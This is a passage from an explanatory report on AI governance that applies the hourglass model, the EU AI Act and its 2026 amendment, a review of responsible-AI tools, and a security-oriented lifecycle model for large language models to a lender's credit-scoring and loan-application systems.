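Mäntymäki and colleagues checked each element of the framework against the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which was still under negotiation. The final Act, published in July 2024, added a chapter on general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act and postponed its rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late.

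The rules will probably apply to the lender. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives credit scoring that denies people a loan as an example of a high-risk use. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the rules apply to stand-alone high-risk systems of this kind from 2 December 2027 and to high-risk AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. A company that follows the EU's official standards can presume that it meets the corresponding requirements, but by October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared.

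The Act's central rule on risk fits the hourglass model well. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires risk management throughout a high-risk system's life cycle. Providers must also test the system before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. A lender that completed the tasks in the example would have done much of this work.

The task list leaves one gap against Article 9, which also requires providers to evaluate new risks that appear in monitoring data after release. T40 calls for a new impact assessment when a system's design changes fundamentally, but no task explicitly requires one after an alarm. The lender could close the gap by reopening the assessment after every alarm in T47.

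The 2026 amendment also affects T43. A company may need sensitive data that it normally has no right to process to find out whether a model disadvantages people because of their health or religion. The original Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. The amendment extends this permission to organizations that use high-risk systems built by others, and to other AI systems and models.

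It may also weaken Burns and colleagues' assumption in the DYNAMO assessment that the whole project is high-risk because it serves critical sectors. The Commission's overview refers more narrowly to AI safety components in critical infrastructure, and the amended Act's definition of a safety component excludes systems that only assist users or improve efficiency. Some of DYNAMO's tools might therefore face lighter rules.

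### Tools for each stage

A task list is more useful if people have tools to carry it out. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews 226 such tools, including checklists, software and documentation templates. It sorts them by nine life cycle stages and six groups of people, from organizational leaders to affected communities.

They found evidence of validation for only 82 tools, or 36.3 percent, even though they accepted hypothetical case studies as evidence. Many of the 82 address several stages, so the following shares add up to more than 100 percent.

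| Stage | Share of validated tools that address it |
| --- | --- |
| Value proposition (whether AI is worth using at all) | 17.1% |
| Problem formulation | 32.9% |
| Data collection | 50.0% |
| Data processing | 53.7% |
| Statistical modeling | 59.8% |
| Testing | 47.6% |
| Validation | 51.2% |
| Deployment | 23.2% |
| Monitoring | 26.8% |

Tools are scarcest at the start and end of the life cycle, where the hourglass model places many of its tasks. A lender, for example, would find plenty of software for measuring bias in its data, but less help with deciding whether to build the model or with monitoring it once it is in use. Only two validated tools, an accountability framework from the US Government Accountability Office and a fairness checklist from Microsoft, covered all nine stages.

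The tools and the hourglass tasks differ even more in whom they address. Kuehnert and colleagues found that 78.0 percent of the validated tools addressed developers and 18.3 percent addressed leaders, a group that includes heads of units and teams. The hourglass model gives most of its tasks to the system owner, who will often be a manager of this kind. Affected communities came last, at 9.8 percent. The hourglass tasks require the lender to consider applicants and let them contest decisions, but consulting them is only a suggestion.

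The review supports treating deployment as a separate stage, since nearly a quarter of the validated tools address it. But Kuehnert and colleagues acknowledge that deployment and monitoring often overlap and that developers often help formulate the problem, so some tools could reasonably be classified differently.

### Language models and finer stages

The four stages are harder to apply to large language models, because several organizations usually share the work. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) divides the life cycle into 32 stages in four layers: data (6 stages), model (9), distribution (5) and application (12). It adds 12 types of operational work and 9 categories of governance, for a total of 53 units.

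Batzolis and colleagues start a new stage where there is a significant change in who could attack the system, what an attacker could reach, or how. For example, developers often train a language model on sample answers first and then on people's rankings of its answers. Batzolis and colleagues separate these steps, which many life cycle models combine, because an attacker would corrupt the sample answers in one and the rankings in the other, and the defenses differ.

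They say earlier models did not clearly separate 13 of the 32 stages. These include deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses, controlling what an AI agent is allowed to do, and decommissioning. The hourglass model has no specific task for the first two. The lender could fit them under algorithm verification (T26) and risk assessment (T41), but it would have to think of these activities itself.

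Batzolis and colleagues also sorted 33 provisions from the EU AI Act, a US risk framework and an international standard by part of the life cycle. Eleven fell in the data and model layers, and ten of these shaped decisions about the system, such as which data to use. The other 22 fell later in the life cycle, and all of them required evidence, such as documentation and logs. In a related finding, researchers at MIT used a language model to classify governance documents by stage and found that the documents mentioned risks most often at deployment and operation.

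These results support the hourglass model's emphasis on early work, because a company could produce all the later evidence for a system that rests on poor early decisions. The split of 10 and 22 is less precise than it looks, because Batzolis and colleagues classified the provisions themselves and say that other analysts might place some of them differently. They derived the stages from existing literature and have not yet tested them with practitioners. They acknowledge that 53 units are a lot to manage and suggest that organizations start with the four layers and the three points where responsibility passes from one layer to the next.

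The last of these handovers, from the company that provides a model to the one that uses it, is the most difficult for the hourglass model, which Mäntymäki and colleagues aim particularly at organizations that develop AI in-house. If the lender bought a language model to read loan applications, it would be responsible for human oversight but would know little about the model's training data. Mäntymäki and colleagues partly anticipated this with T27, under which an organization with limited access to an algorithm reviews whatever documentation is available and decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable. The lender could refuse to use the language model, but it could not carry out the earlier tasks on the supplier's behalf.
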